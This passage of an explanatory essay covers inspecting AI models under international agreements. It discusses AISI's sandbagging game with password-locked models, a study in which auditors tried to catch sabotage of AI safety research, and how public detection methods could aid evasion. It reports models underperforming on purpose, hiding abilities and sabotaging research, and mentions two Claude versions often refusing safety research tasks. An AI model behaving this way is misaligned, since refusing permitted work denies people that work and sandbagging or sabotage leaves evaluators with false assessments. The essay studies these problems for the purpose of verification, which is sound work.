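Real tests usually fall somewhere between these extremes. In AISI's game, the honest model's double negatives made it look suspicious to people reading its answers and also set off a detector that read its internal signals. The blue team could have counted these as two pieces of evidence, although both had the same innocent cause. Two tests that rely on the chain of thought, or two AI auditors built on the same model, may be correlated in the same way. An inspector therefore learns more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as internal signals and logs of real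 use, than by repeating one kind.

The invented test is also better than some real tests. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, studied sabotage rather than sandbagging. A human researcher stood in for a misbehaving model and carried out AI safety experiments, some honestly and some not. Then 25 people did 104 audits of the records, with 90 minutes and AI help for each. At one threshold of suspicion, they caught 51 percent of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31 percent of the honest work. At a lower threshold, they caught 82 percent of the sabotage but wrongly flagged 73 percent of the honest work.

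If 5 percent of research projects were sabotaged, a project flagged at the first of these thresholds would have only an 8 percent chance of being sabotaged, and one flagged at the lower threshold would have less than a 6 percent chance. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent were sabotaged, about 1.6 percent of the flagged projects would be. The best AI auditors seemed to do better than the people, though the sample was too small to be sure.

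Combining audits helped, probably because the auditors did not all miss the same things. A typical audit fully identified 17 percent of the acts of sabotage in the material it covered, but the human auditors between them fully identified 14 of the 33 acts. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no person had noticed. Someone still has to pick the correct suspicions out of the wrong ones, however.

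The last row of the table covers concealers that can defeat both tests. None of the 50 is flagged, while some honest models are flagged by accident, so a model without a flag is slightly more likely than average to be a concealer, at 6 percent instead of 5. The 80 percent detection rate would have come from weaker or staged models, and the inspector might not know that it no longer applied.

Clean results are still useful. If only a fifth of concealers can defeat the tests and the tests always catch the rest, two clean results leave a chance of about 1.3 percent that a model is a concealer, well below 5 percent. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four advanced models, which is good evidence against clumsy or frequent sabotage and weaker evidence against skilled sabotage. Two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused to do safety research tasks,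 but evaluators can see a refusal. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test. In the example, they would have to guess how many of the 50 concealers could get past both tests, though nobody has caught such a model.

### Should inspectors publish their methods?

Washington did not reveal which Soviet missile signals it could intercept, and publishing how inspectors detect hiding in AI carries a similar risk of making evasion easier. A dishonest developer could read the paper and adjust its training. Models also learn from public text, so a later model might absorb a description of the test even if its developer did not intend it to. Shenoy and colleagues used newly designed experiments partly because a model may recognise published ones from its training.

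Secrecy has drawbacks too. Researchers found many of the weaknesses described above because they could read about and try one another's methods. If a secret test stops a company from releasing a product, the company cannot check whether the test flags 10 percent of honest models or 70 percent. Both the AISI team and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released much of their material, including AISI's underperforming models, which others can practise on.

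One compromise is to publish the general method and its error rates but keep the questions and the detectors secret. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an ideal of double-blind testing, in which the evaluator could not directly access the model's parameters and the developer would not know which tests the evaluator ran. This would require secure computers, since a developer that runs the tests on its own machines can read the questions. Even then, secret tests become less useful as people use them and details leak, so evaluators would have to keep writing new ones.

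Daley proposes testing ways of cheating "without publishing an evasion manual". Some of the work could be public, while a panel with security clearance, or one that all sides trust, would handle the sensitive parts. The panel would keep the methods secret but release its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. The proposal concerns computing limits, but it would suit tests of models too. Its weak point is the panel's membership, because an American expert who learned how to detect cheating by a Chinese model could in principle tell an American company how to avoid detection. Daley accepts that there can be no shared assurance if the parties do not trust the panel.

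It would help inspectors to use methods that still work when everyone knows about them. Training a model on a correct worked answer may be one such method, because it does not depend on surprise. But AISI tried it only on models with built-in passwords, and nobody in the game had built a model to resist it.

### Who decides, and how sure should they be?

How much uncertainty to accept is a political judgement, as it was in the test-ban talks of 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to make the same judgement, preferably before the first accusation, while nobody knows which party will be accused.

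The parties would also have to decide who rules on an ambiguous result. A developer has too much to lose from a finding against its own model to judge it impartially, and a government may want to protect its companies. A commission of diplomats can deadlock, as the INF Treaty's did over Russia's 9M729 missile. A technical panel could decide whether a test understated what the model can do, and by how much, and leave the commission to decide what should follow.

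The two governments could set up such a panel before they agree on any limits. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises.

A clause based on effect makes the panel's job easier because the panel does not have to decide why the model scored badly. Such a standard could resemble the rules of AISI's game, which counted a model as underperforming if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it and the difference was statistically significant over 100 questions. The statistical test uses only the questions whose result changed. If a model gets 12 questions right only with the password and 2 right only without it, the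 gap is 10 points, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.3 percent of the time. With 30 and 20, the gap is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.

Real inspectors have no password, so they would compare a model's scores before and after training it on a worked answer. A large rise shows that the first test understated the model's ability, and an effect-based clause requires no further proof. If the higher score is over the limit, the restrictions apply. The method works less well for tendencies. Training a model on examples of obeying a rule changes how it behaves, so a later test cannot show whether it would have broken the rule before.

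To win, AISI's blue team also had to be at least 90 percent confident that each underperformer was underperforming and no more than 50 percent confident that any honest model was, and a referee had to find its evidence clear. The last condition matters because even useful evidence can fail to convince people. In the first phase, the blue team would have reached somewhat better answers by relying on the detector of internal signals, but did not trust it enough. A commission of rival governments would be harder to convince.

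The confidence required should depend on what happens next. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection, and the numbers in the example could be matched to steps of this kind:

- One flag, at 30 percent, justifies another test of a different kind, which costs the developer some time.
- Two independent flags, at 77 percent, could justify holding a release until evaluators have trained the model on worked answers. Out of 1,000 models, this would delay about 42, and nine or ten of them would be honest.
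- A finding that the developer broke its promise needs evidence about people, such as training records, internal messages or a witness.

Flags on the model's answers, however many there are, cannot replace evidence of what people at the company knew or intended. Some governments made a similar mistake when they treated Iraq's obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. But the panel should still ask whether a model was hiding something even after it has a reliable score because, as AISI explains in its summary, a model that sandbags on one test may be deceptive in other ways that nobody has tested.
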